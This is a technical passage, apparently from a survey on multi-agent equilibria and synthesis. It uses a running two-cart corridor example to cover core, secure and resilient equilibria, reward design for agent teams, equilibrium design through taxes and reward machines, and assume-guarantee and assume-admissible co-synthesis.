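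With two or more agents, E-Core and A-Core are 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as E-Nash and A-Nash. Checking whether a given profile is in the core is also 2EXPTIME-complete, whereas the same check for Nash equilibrium is only PSPACE-complete. The core check is harder because it requires working out what each coalition of losers could force however the other agents respond, which is a synthesis problem. Checking that a specific proposed deviation works is PSPACE-complete.

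The method doesn't carry over directly to agents who want a high average payoff. ATL* with payoff guarantees can express that a coalition secures more than some fixed amount. But Najib points out that the amount a coalition has to beat depends on the profile being tested. The core can also be empty when there are more than two such agents.

Another objection to the core is that it counts every possible reply to a deviation, including replies that would hurt the agents who make them. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a strong core, where a deviation must work if the others change nothing and also against every reply that leaves all the original winners still winning. For example, the profile in which A goes only at odd steps and B always waits is not in the strong core. B could start going at even steps and threaten to go at every step after a crash. A could then block B only by giving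 up its own deliveries, so that reply no longer counts. The one-sided profile remains in the strong core, because B gains nothing while A keeps going at every step.

The strong core can be empty in games with four or more agents. A computer search through small games found an example. The known algorithm for E-Core on the strong core takes triply exponential time.

A coalition's own agreement may also be unstable, so a test called semi-strong equilibrium counts a group's deviation only if the group's new strategy is itself a Nash equilibrium. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) credits the idea to Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz. Under a shared goal the restriction makes no difference, because the team can always move to a team-optimal profile, and every such profile is a Nash equilibrium.

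### Protocols among parties who do not trust each other

The tests so far check whether deviating agents gain. The alternating profile passes all of them, but a rival firm could still abuse it. If cart A goes at every step, its own goal still holds, so it gains nothing, but cart B never delivers again.

Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, study this kind of malice in protocols for exchanging items online. If Alice sends Bob her item first, Bob can keep it and send nothing back. The usual remedy is a trusted third party with the power to make Bob comply. The researchers ask when agents can do without one, assuming pessimistically that they will harm others whenever they lose nothing by it.

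The researchers call a profile a strong secure equilibrium if no coalition has a harmful deviation, meaning one that leaves every member at least as well off and makes somebody outside the coalition worse off. This extends secure equilibria, previously studied mainly for two players, to coalitions of any size. A protocol is safe if no alliance can wrong an outsider without wronging one of its own members. They proved that a protocol is safe exactly when every way of following it is a strong secure equilibrium in which nobody is wronged.

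No safe protocol exists for a single exchange between Alice and Bob alone. But suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange items forever, each acting as go-between for the other two, and everyone stops dealing with anyone who cheats. If Charlie helped Alice cheat Bob, Bob would stop trading with Charlie too. Charlie would lose future exchanges and gain nothing, so a rational Charlie would refuse to help.

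The carts can use a similar threat. Each cart alternates with the other until the first crash, then goes at every step, as the building's owner programmed cart A to do earlier. If both carts do this, neither can shut the other out without ruining itself. The table compares the profiles when the carts have separate goals.

| Profile | Nash equilibrium | Strong Nash equilibrium | In the core | Safe |
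|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Both-go | yes | no | no | no |
| Alternating | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alternating, with permanent retaliation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Safety protects only the agents in the model. If we add the building's owner as a third agent, who is harmed by any crash, no protocol is safe, because the two carts can always agree to crash at every third step and still keep delivering. Brice and colleagues therefore keep the system-wide requirement separate, as a condition that must hold when everyone follows the protocol.

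Under a shared goal, every profile is a strong secure equilibrium, including those in which the carts crash forever. This is because all agents do equally well in every outcome, so no coalition can harm an outsider without harming itself. Only the further condition that nobody is wronged rules out any profiles, and that condition amounts to the shared goal.

To find such equilibria, Brice uses a game between a Prover, who proposes each move, and a Challenger, who can accept or replace it. The game records which agents have deviated. Challenger wins if some agent ends up worse off than promised but no deviator does. The record of deviators makes the game exponentially large in the number of agents, but agents are never removed from the record, so an algorithm can solve the game piece by piece in polynomial memory. The problem is PSPACE-complete for parity goals defined directly on the states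 of the game, and EXPTIME-complete if each goal is given as a separate automaton.

Brice also shows how to include agents that don't fit the assumption of rational malice. We can model a fully trusted agent as one that is wronged whenever anybody else is, and a fully hostile agent as one that always wins. No threat can restrain the hostile agent because it has nothing to lose, and a broken component is similar in this respect.

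### Departures without a motive

An engineer who programs both carts can ignore rivalry between them, but must still consider a jammed motor, a replacement cart with old software, or an intruder who takes over a controller. These are the best reasons for a designer to study departures from a plan, and in each case an agent can depart from the plan without gaining anything.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define separate tests for departures with and without a motive. A profile σ is k-resilient if, for every group C of at most k agents, every joint strategy τ of that group and every member i,

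uᵢ(τ, σ₋C) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

It is t-immune if, for every group T of at most t agents, every joint strategy τ of that group and every agent i outside it,

uᵢ(τ, σ₋T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

A strategy profile is resilient if agents who deviate from it don't gain, and immune if their deviation doesn't harm the other agents. A 1-resilient profile is a Nash equilibrium. For larger groups, k-resilience is stricter than strong Nash equilibrium because it rules out a group deviation even if only one member gains. Abraham and colleagues chose this stricter condition because one party may control the whole group, for instance by hijacking several computers in a network.

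Halpern illustrates the difference with agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each receives 2. If some leave, they receive 1 and the rest receive 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, since nobody can get more than 2. But it isn't 1-immune, because a single departure leaves everyone who stays with nothing.

When agents share a goal, resilience means that no group of a given size can raise the shared payoff by changing its actions, and immunity means that no such group can lower it. A team-optimal plan is k-resilient for every k, because no change can raise the payoff further. A designer who has found such a plan therefore only needs to check immunity.

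No plan for the two carts is 1-immune with respect to the full requirement, because a cart that breaks down can't deliver. The engineer must decide what should still hold after a fault. If B stops outside the corridor, A should keep delivering without a crash, and the alternating profile ensures this. If B might instead go at any time, A can avoid every crash only by waiting forever, so no program for A can guarantee both deliveries and safety. The engineer then needs another safeguard, such as a barrier that cuts B's power. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes the test by allowing each unaffected agent to lose up to a fixed amount r, and studies how hard it is to find profiles that are both resilient and immune in this sense.

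Immunity is close to ordinary fault tolerance in distributed computing, which assumes that up to t components may do anything and that the rest follow the protocol, so the designer doesn't need to know what anybody wants. Its weakness is the limit on t. Abraham and colleagues cite measurements of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which almost 70% of users shared no files. A guarantee that holds only while fewer than a third of users misbehave would be useless there, but an analysis of incentives can allow for every user being selfish.

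Knowing the deviators' motives can reduce the number of agents a designer needs. Suppose n agents want to replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves, despite k colluding selfish agents and t faulty ones. According to Halpern, they can do this without knowing one another's payoffs if n > 3k + 3t, so a selfish agent raises the required number as much as a faulty one does. Tolerating one faulty agent requires a group of four, and tolerating one faulty and one selfish agent requires seven. If the payoffs are known and the agents have a way to punish deviators, n > 2k + 3t is enough, which reduces seven to six. With cryptography and a public register of keys, n > k + t is enough for an approximate version, so three agents suffice.

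### When punishment makes faults worse

A threat that deters a selfish agent can do serious damage when an agent deviates by accident, as in the secret-sharing protocol of Abraham and colleagues. Each of n players holds a share of a secret, and at least m shares are needed to reconstruct it. Every player wants to learn the secret, so a selfish player might collect the others' shares and withhold its own.

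The protocol prevents this by running in rounds. In each round, a mediator, which the players can replace with a joint computation, hands out new shares. The shares encode the real secret with probability α and a dummy value otherwise. The players can't tell which until they have combined their shares. If anyone withholds a share, everyone stops permanently.

Suppose learning the secret together is worth 1 to a player, learning it alone is worth 4, and not learning it is worth 0. A player who withholds a share expects at most 4α, so honesty is the best choice if α is at most 1/4. With α = 1/4, the protocol takes four rounds on average. If all n shares are needed, even n − 1 colluding players can't gain by deviating, but one broken computer that sends nothing leaves everyone without the secret. To tolerate faults as well, the researchers set m low enough for the working players to reconstruct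 the secret from their shares.

The carts' permanent retaliation has the same flaw. Suppose a sensor error makes B go out of turn once. Under the plain alternating profile, the carts crash once and then resume deliveries. Under the profile that is safe against a malicious rival, both carts respond by going at every step, and neither ever delivers again. An engineer who owns both carts should leave out the threat of retaliation, since neither cart has the motive it protects against.

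Rival firms could compromise on a limited penalty, in which a cart that goes out of turn must wait for the next ten steps while the other goes. If B makes a mistake, normal service resumes after the penalty. Whether this deters deliberate abuse depends on the firms' goals. If A goes out of turn at every opportunity, it still makes one delivery every twelve steps, so a firm that wants only G F a loses nothing. The penalty would deter a firm that cares about its average, because its deliveries would fall from 1/2 per step to 1/12.

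## Choosing each agent's reward so that equilibria serve the team

A designer may want to give each agent in a team its own reward, and program it to change its behaviour whenever that raises its reward, rather than give the agents a joint plan. Finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete when the agents see different things, and a designer who has found one may still be unable to send it to thousands of agents, or to recompute it whenever one of them breaks down. Agents that pursue their own rewards settle only in a Nash equilibrium, so the designer has to choose rewards for which every equilibrium is good for the team. Shoham and colleagues saw little use for equilibrium analysis in a team with one designer, because its agents aren't free to deviate from their programs, but these agents are programmed to deviate from any joint behaviour when doing so raises their own reward.

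### Paying agents for their own contribution

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) sets out a research programme on this problem at NASA. The programme was meant for large systems of learning agents with little central communication, such as fleets of planetary exploration vehicles or network routers. Wolpert and Tumer compare the designer to a competition regulator. The regulator can only add penalties to interests that firms already have, while the designer of a machine chooses its interests.

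They call a system factored if each agent's reward agrees with the team's value about every change that the agent can make alone. If gᵢ is agent i's reward and G is the team's value, this means that

gᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ gᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) exactly when G(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ G(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Even when the agents' rewards add up to the team's value, the equilibria may not serve the team. In rush-hour traffic, the drivers' travel times add up to the total travel time, but a driver who saves a minute may delay the others by ten minutes in total.

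Paying every agent the whole of G makes the system factored, but in a large team an agent can hardly detect its own effect on G. The designer can remove some of this noise by subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own behaviour:

gᵢ(σ) = G(σ) − Dᵢ(σ₋ᵢ).

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls this a difference utility. It is always factored, because Dᵢ cancels out when agent i compares two of its options. If Dᵢ is the value the team would have without agent i, the reward is the agent's marginal contribution. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film.

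In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested such rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest when x is 6. There are too many agents for every night to have six visitors, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

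| Each agent's reward | Team's value after 2,000 weeks |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The value of the whole week | 6.01 |
| Its marginal contribution | 13.05 |

With equal shares, an agent earns e^(−x/6) on a night with x visitors. Quieter nights give higher rewards, so the agents spread out evenly, about 24 to a night, and every night is overcrowded. With marginal contributions, an agent that left the crowd of 132 for a night with six visitors would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18 and receive a negative reward. It therefore stays in the crowd, where its presence reduces the night's value by almost nothing.

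Agents rewarded with the value of the whole week also reached the optimum, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents rewarded with their marginal contributions. They also had to know the attendance on all seven nights, whereas a marginal contribution depends only on attendance on the agent's own night.

Rewarding each agent with the team's value or with its marginal contribution to that value gives the same equilibria, since the two rewards differ only by a term that the agent can't affect. Marginal contributions make learning faster but don't remove equilibria that fall short of the joint optimum. There is also a limit to how much noise a designer can remove from an agent's reward. Suppose one agent chooses a number x, another chooses a number y, and the team's value is xy. A reward that depends only on x can't guide the first agent correctly, because raising x helps the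 team when y is positive and hurts it when y is negative.

### Why local improvement comes to a stop

Agents that keep improving their own rewards may never settle. In the earlier game with two switches, for example, one of the agents always has a reason to move. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of games in which this can't happen. A game is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of the strategy profile such that, for every agent i and every change that i can make alone,

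uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) = Φ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − Φ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Whenever an agent improves its own payoff, it raises Φ by the same amount. If the agents make such improvements one at a time, they can never return to an earlier profile, because Φ would have to fall. If there are finitely many profiles, the agents must therefore eventually reach one where none of them can improve its payoff alone.

Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma connected potential games to the distributed control of machines in 2009. Marginal-contribution rewards always produce a potential game whose potential is the team's value G, so any move that improves an agent's own reward also raises G. Agents that move at the same time can still get in each other's way, as the two firms did when both switched their carts to the even steps. Knowing that each improving move raises G also doesn't usefully limit the number of moves,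 because there may be an enormous number of profiles.

### Covering two sites

Drones that watch the edge of a wildfire have to solve a covering problem. Each drone chooses a site, and the team earns the value of every site that has at least one drone. Suppose sites X and Y are worth 1 each. Drone 1 can cover X or Y, while drone 2 can cover X or nothing. The team does best when drone 1 covers Y and drone 2 covers X, which earns 2.

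With marginal-contribution rewards, an agent earns its site's value if it is alone there and nothing otherwise. Suppose agent 1 covers X and agent 2 covers nothing. Agent 1 earns 1 and would earn the same at Y. Agent 2 would earn nothing at X, because agent 1 already covers it. Neither agent gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium, although the team earns only 1.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study a wider family of rewards. When a site of value v has k agents in total, each earns v·f(k), where the designer chooses f. Marginal contribution is the case where f(1) = 1 and f(k) = 0 for every larger k. Every choice of f gives a potential game, whose potential is the sum of v·(f(1) + … + f(k)) over all sites.

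Suppose the designer sets f(2) = 1/2. Agent 2 then earns 1/2 by joining agent 1 at X. This halves agent 1's reward, so agent 1 moves to the empty site, Y, and the team earns 2. The rewards lead to this result even though they aren't factored, since agent 2's move to X raised its own reward but added nothing to the team's value.

The same rule can do harm in other cases. If Y is worth only 0.4, agent 1 prefers half of X to the whole of Y, so both agents stay at X.

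| Value of Y | Best plan | Equilibria with marginal contributions | Equilibria with f(2) = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 and 1.4 | 1 |

### Guarantees for the worst and the best equilibrium

Two ratios measure a reward rule's performance, and higher is better for both. The price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the value of the best joint plan, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A designer who doesn't yet know the sites or the agents needs the lowest value of each ratio over all covering problems.

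Rewarding each agent with its marginal contribution guarantees a price of anarchy of 1/2. If an equilibrium leaves empty a site that the best plan covers, the agent that the best plan sends there could move there and receive the site's full value, so its current reward must be at least that much. Different empty sites correspond to different agents, and the agents' marginal contributions never add up to more than the team's current value. The empty sites in the best plan are therefore worth no more in total than what the team already has, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the equilibrium. The two-site example reaches this limit. Rewarding every agent with the team's full value gives the same guarantee because the equilibria are the same.

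Martin Gairing found a better rule in 2009. When up to ten agents can choose the same site, it gives a lone agent the full value, each of two agents about 42% of it, and each of three about 25%. As the maximum number of agents at a site grows, the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, and no other function f does better. If at most two agents can choose the same site, the best rule is the f(2) = 1/2 used above, with a guarantee of 2/3.

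Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that a designer cannot get this improvement without making the best equilibrium worse. Their formula gives the following limits when any number of agents may share a site and f never increases with k.

| Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | Highest possible guarantee for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.632 | 0.632 |

Marginal contribution is the only rule in the family that always makes the best plan an equilibrium. Some learning algorithms lead agents to the best equilibrium, so a designer who uses one of them may prefer marginal contribution despite its weaker worst-case guarantee.

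The trade-off arises because each agent knows only the sites it can choose and how many agents are at them. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that the trade-off disappears if each agent also knows the value of the best empty site that it or the agents linked to it by overlapping choices could cover. If the best empty site among its own options is worth at least as much, the agent uses marginal contribution, and otherwise it uses Gairing's rule. The worst equilibrium then keeps Gairing's guarantee, and the best plan is always an equilibrium. In the two-site example, agent 2 uses Gairing's rule and joins agent 1 at X because agent 1 could cover Y instead. Agent 1 uses marginal contribution, earns nothing at the shared site, and leaves for Y even when Y is worth only 0.4.

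Letting agents change their choices in groups also helps. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) studies equilibria that no group of up to k agents can improve by changing their choices together. If k equals the team's size and every agent maximises the team's value, the guarantee rises to 1, but the agents then choose a joint plan.

Similar methods apply beyond covering. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study agents that each choose a set of resources. They calculate the exact price of anarchy for any reward rule and find the best rule with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The resulting guarantee holds for any algorithm that brings the agents to an equilibrium. In a companion paper, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) apply the method to assigning vehicles to targets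 and to storing data in wireless networks. Their guarantees often match or beat those of the best known approximation algorithms.

### Adding incentives to goals that agents already have

A designer can write every reward from scratch only if the agents have no goals yet. The rival firms' carts already have goals, so the building's owner can only add charges or payments. Researchers in formal verification use the term "equilibrium design" for changing incentives in this way so that the agents' equilibria satisfy a temporal requirement.

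*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies how taxes on actions can change what agents do. Each agent has an LTL goal and pays a cost for its actions. Its first priority is to achieve the goal, and its second is to keep its average cost low. An outside authority, the principal, can tax actions but can't alter goals. In one example, two robots' only goal is never to crash into each other, and the principal can use taxes to get them to collect apples and deliver them to a basket. Taxes can work here because the robots have many ways to avoid crashing, and the principal only has to make the ways that deliver apples cheaper than the others.

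The principal can ask whether some tax scheme makes the requirement hold in at least one equilibrium, or in all of them. The first question reduces to E-Nash on the game without costs. Taxes can make every action equally expensive, so that costs don't affect anyone's choice, and no tax scheme can create an equilibrium that the cost-free game lacks. Taxes are therefore useful mainly for removing bad equilibria.

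To remove a bad equilibrium, the principal must make some agent want to leave it without giving up its goal. Hyland and colleagues worked out when this is possible for a finite set of bad profiles. The principal must find a deviation from each profile such that no single agent's deviations form a cycle. No tax could support such a cycle, because the agent would have to prefer a first run to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

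The tax may also need to depend on the past. A static scheme always charges the same amount for the same actions in the same state, while a dynamic scheme can depend on the whole history. Hyland and colleagues proved that dynamic schemes can sometimes make every equilibrium satisfy the requirement when no static scheme can. This is partly because a dynamic scheme can keep charging after a violation. Agents care about long-run averages, which a fixed charge for a single violation does not affect.

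No tax of either kind can make the corridor safe if the firms' goals are G F a and G F b. The run with a crash at every third step satisfies both goals, and each cart can deter the other from breaking the pattern by threatening permanent retaliation. A cart would never give up its goal to save tax, so every tax scheme has an equilibrium that produces this run.

Extra rewards have more influence on agents that only want a high average payoff. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) gives the principal a fixed budget to divide into extra rewards for particular agents in particular states. The number of possible schemes grows quickly, and two carts, four states and a budget of 4 already allow 495. To test a scheme, the paper's algorithm uses punishment strategies as EVE does, but each agent must earn at least as much in the run as it could while being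 punished.

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with two robots that repeatedly cross a small grid. Each can pass through either of two middle squares, and both routes give it an average payoff of 1/2, so the robots may keep meeting in the same square forever. Suppose the principal chooses a different middle square for each robot and pays it 1 extra each time it crosses there. Its average payoff on that route rises to 1, and in every equilibrium the robots end up using separate routes.

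Rewards attached to states aren't always enough, because the right reward can depend on how an agent reached a state. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, instead use reward machines, which are finite-state programs that reward agents according to what has happened so far. In one example, a robot should carry goods from a loading point to a delivery point through the left corridor, because the right one is under maintenance. The state at the delivery point is the same whichever corridor the robot used, so the principal needs a record of the route to reward only deliveries made through the left one.

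Without payments, the robot might shuttle between the loading point and the right corridor forever, which is worth 0 to the principal. Paying 1 for each correct delivery raises the principal's worst result to 2/3 per step, after subtracting the payments. Paying only for every second delivery raises it to 5/6. Paying less often still brings it as close to 1 as the principal likes, so there is no best machine, and Najib and Perelli's algorithm looks for an approximate solution. The example assumes the robot cares only about its long-run average and will wait any length of time to be paid.

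| Incentive and aim | In some equilibrium | In every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, agents with LTL goals, LTL requirement | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, upper bound unknown |
| Budgeted rewards, mean-payoff agents, LTL requirement | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Budgeted rewards, mean-payoff agents, GR(1) requirement | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Reward machines, mean-payoff agents, higher average for the principal | in P^NP | in P^NP |

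Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that would be in NP if the proof checker could instantly solve any NP problem. For mean-payoff agents, finding rewards that give at least one good equilibrium is in the same complexity class as checking whether one already exists.

### What the designer gains and gives up

A reward rule for covering problems lets a designer write the agents' programs before knowing how many agents there will be, which sites they can reach or what the sites are worth. If a drone fails or the fire spreads, the working drones adjust by responding to their own rewards, and the same guarantee applies to the new problem. Simulations in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) suggest that the rule that is best when all agents can communicate also performs well when some links fail.

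Equilibrium design offers less of this freedom, because the principal needs a complete model of the game and has to solve a hard problem before the agents start. It suits a principal who can't program the agents.

Even in covering problems, agents that adapt locally can lose up to 37% of the achievable value under the best local rule. If each agent chooses from the same list of sets of sites, this rule's guarantee matches that of the best efficient central method, because no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the achievable value unless P = NP. But if each agent covers a single site, as in the example with X and Y, finding the best plan is a matching problem, which a central computer can solve exactly in polynomial time. In that case, a designer who can collect the data and send out the answer should compute the plan centrally.

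The guarantees also apply only once the agents have reached an equilibrium, and they concern a value that can be partly achieved. Getting half the value of a set of sites is still useful, but a requirement such as G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c either holds or fails. When the carts share that requirement as their goal, the one-sided profile, which fails the requirement, is still an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 0.

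## Components that each have a specification and rely on the others

Engineers often divide a system among several teams, each of which builds one component to its own specification. A team may rewrite its component at any time, as long as the new version still meets that specification. The other teams can rely on the component to meet its specification, so they needn't prepare for sabotage, but they can't rely on a particular program. This arrangement lies between full cooperation, in which one designer fixes every strategy, and the self-interest that rational verification assumes. Co-synthesis is the task of constructing several processes with separate specifications.

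### A sender and a repeater

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give an example with two processes that each switch one output on or off. We can picture the outputs as lamps that both processes can see. The sender must light its lamp again and again, but never at two steps in a row. The repeater must light its lamp at exactly those steps that follow a flash from the sender. If o₁ and o₂ mean that the sender's and the repeater's lamps are on, the specifications are

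φ₁ = G F o₁ ∧ G (o₁ → X ¬o₁)

φ₂ = G (X o₂ ↔ o₁),

where → means "if … then" and ↔ means "exactly when".

Cooperative co-synthesis requires only two programs whose joint run satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂. In one solution, both processes count steps, with the sender flashing at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the repeater at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on. If the sender's team later makes it flash at every odd step, the new sender still meets φ₁, but the unchanged repeater violates φ₂. A cooperative solution does not guarantee that one program will still meet its specification after the other changes.

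Competitive co-synthesis requires each process to meet its own specification whatever the other does. The repeater can do this by watching the sender's lamp and copying it one step later. φ₂ then holds whatever program the sender's team installs, even a faulty one. But such robust programs often don't exist. If we also require the repeater to flash again and again, no program can guarantee this, because the sender might stay dark forever.

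Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, proposed a rule between these two in 2007. They call the processes "conditionally competitive", because each may obstruct the other, but not at the price of violating its own specification. A pair of programs must meet three conditions:

1. Whatever the second process does, the run satisfies φ₂ → φ₁.
2. Whatever the first process does, the run satisfies φ₁ → φ₂.
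3. When the two programs run together, the run satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂.

The copying repeater now passes even if it has to flash infinitely often, because any sender that meets φ₁ gives it infinitely many flashes to copy. Either team can replace its process with another that meets the same specification alongside the existing partner, and the partner's specification will still hold. For three processes, *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) requires each process to meet its specification as long as the other two meet theirs.

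The rule has no solution when one process needs more than the other's specification guarantees. Bloem and colleagues show this by requiring that the repeater never stay dark for two steps in a row, which adds G (¬o₂ → X o₂) to φ₂. The pair can still meet both specifications if the sender flashes at every second step. But a sender that flashes at every third step also meets φ₁, and no repeater can meet φ₂ alongside it, so the engineer would have to require the faster rhythm in φ₁.

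Condition 3 prevents a process from satisfying φ₂ → φ₁ by making φ₂ fail. Bloem and colleagues compare such a process to a football coach who promises to win unless a player gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes.

An engineer who builds only one component faces the same danger, because the rest of the system appears in its specification only as an assumption. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) address this in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* by ranking programs on a scale of 14 levels of cooperation. At the highest level, the component ensures both its guarantees and the assumptions by itself. At a lower level, it ensures its guarantees if the assumptions hold, and always leaves the other components a way to satisfy those assumptions. The algorithm builds a program for the highest achievable level, and the program moves to a higher one if the other components turn out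 to be helpful. Building the program takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like ordinary LTL synthesis.

### Peterson's protocol

Chatterjee and Henzinger tested their rule on two programs that share a resource, such as a printer, which only one may use at a time. A program raises a flag when it wants the resource, and must then eventually get it. The algorithm could choose among eight waiting conditions for each program.

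Cooperative co-synthesis can produce programs that strictly take turns. If one makes a single request and then stops, the other waits forever for its next turn. Competitive co-synthesis has no solution here. Assume-guarantee synthesis produced Peterson's protocol, a classic algorithm for mutual exclusion. A program that wants the resource raises its flag, gives the other program priority, and then waits only while the other program has both its flag up and priority.

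In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) synthesised the protocol in 19 seconds, then took 55 seconds to extend one of the programs with a new variable while keeping the other program as it was. Synthesising both extended programs from scratch took 263 seconds. Their method also lets programs keep some variables private, which real programs usually need. With private variables, assume-guarantee synthesis is undecidable even for simple safety requirements, so they search for programs with limited memory, as in bounded synthesis.

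### Secure equilibria as an engineering tool

An algorithm can find assume-guarantee solutions by looking for a special kind of Nash equilibrium. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, consider players whose first priority is to achieve their own goal and whose second is to make the other player's goal fail. Let v₁ and v₂ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Player 1 prefers the result (v₁′, v₂′) to (v₁, v₂) if

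v₁′ > v₁, or v₁′ = v₁ and v₂′ < v₂.

A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium under these preferences. Equivalently, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which neither player can harm the other without also harming itself.

Suppose two programs together satisfy φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Neither process can improve its own result, so the pair is a secure equilibrium unless one process can make the other's specification fail while still meeting its own. The second process can't do this if every program it might switch to produces a run on which φ₂ fails or φ₁ holds. This is equivalent to φ₂ → φ₁, which is condition 1 of assume-guarantee synthesis. Swapping the two processes gives condition 2. The assume-guarantee solutions are therefore exactly the secure equilibria in which both specifications hold. In the printer example, Chatterjee and Henzinger add a third player, a scheduler that decides which program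 runs next and only has to give each program infinitely many turns.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium would be too weak for this purpose because it allows systems that an engineer would consider broken. Suppose the repeater must never stay dark for two steps in a row, but the sender flashes only at every third step. The repeater violates its specification, yet this is a Nash equilibrium because no other repeater would do better.

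The second priority is a mathematical way to cover every program that another team might install while still meeting its specification. A team with no hostile intentions could still happen to install the version that is worst for the other component. Secure equilibria help an engineer design components that keep working when other parts of the system change, whereas rational verification uses equilibria to work out how agents with their own interests might behave.

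The method allows a program to satisfy φ₂ → φ₁ after an unexpected move by making φ₂ fail too, which engineers may not want. For example, the carts that alternate until the first crash and then always go are an assume-guarantee solution for the goals G F a and G F b. If B delivers infinitely often, there has never been a crash, so A has delivered at every odd step. But as we saw earlier, a single mistake ends all deliveries.

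*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) describes a similar problem in an operating system. A device driver asks a scheduler to run two tasks. The scheduler must run task 1 within three rounds of a request and task 2 exactly three rounds after a request, and must never run both at once. The driver must keep requesting both tasks, but may not repeat a request that is still waiting. One assume-guarantee solution fixes the exact order and timing of all requests and replies. If either component deviates, the scheduler stops running tasks and the driver requests both constantly, so both specifications fail. This solution is undesirable because a scheduler should keep working when requests come in a different order.

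### Letting teams choose independently

Under the assume-guarantee rule, the two teams' programs also have to match. In one solution for the carts, A takes the odd steps and B the even ones, and in another they do the reverse. If A's team picks its program from the first solution and B's team from the second, the carts crash at step 1 and retaliate forever. The rule therefore lets one team change its program while the other's stays fixed, but it doesn't let both teams choose freely at the same time.

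Brenguier and colleagues proposed assume-admissible synthesis to remove this need for coordination. It uses best-effort strategies, which game theorists call admissible. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal whenever the other does and also in at least one case where the other doesn't. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy dominates it. The rule requires each process to have a strategy that

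1. is best-effort for its own goal, and
2. achieves that goal against every combination of best-effort strategies by the others.

In the operating system, the driver's best-effort strategies are those that never repeat a request that is still waiting and always eventually make a new one. The scheduler can now serve every such driver, whatever order the requests come in. If both requests arrive together, it runs task 1 immediately and task 2 when it is due. Otherwise, it runs each task when it is due.

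Any combination of strategies that satisfy the rule works, so each team can choose without consulting the others. If some teams install arbitrary best-effort strategies, every remaining process still achieves its goal. To find suitable strategies, the algorithm gives each state a value for each process. The value is 1 if the process can force its goal from that state, −1 if the goal is no longer achievable under any behaviour, and 0 otherwise. A best-effort strategy never moves to a state with a lower value. For goals of the form "again and again", the whole problem takes polynomial time if every process sees the full state.

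However, the rule fails for the carts. Always going is a best-effort strategy for cart A because, for any strategy under which A would wait at some point, cart B might be programmed to wait forever if A goes at that point and to go forever if A waits. Against that B, only always going achieves A's goal. B therefore has to allow for an A that always goes, and no strategy lets B achieve its own goal against such an A. The table gives the results for all the examples, worked out from the definitions.

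| Specifications | Cooperative | Competitive | Assume-guarantee | Assume-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater copies the sender | solution | solution | solution | solution |
| Repeater must also flash again and again | solution | none | solution | solution |
| Repeater must never be dark for two steps in a row | solution | none | none | none |
| Carts with goals G F a and G F b | solution | none | solution | none |

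Rewriting teams' specifications is another way to give them more freedom. *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (Nayak and Schmuck, 2024) gives an example in which two players move a token around a graph. Player 1 wants the token to visit point v₁ again and again, and player 2 wants the same for v₂. Each player also has one move that sends the token into a dead end, where both goals fail. In an ordinary secure equilibrium, the players follow a fixed route and punish any departure by moving the token into the dead end.

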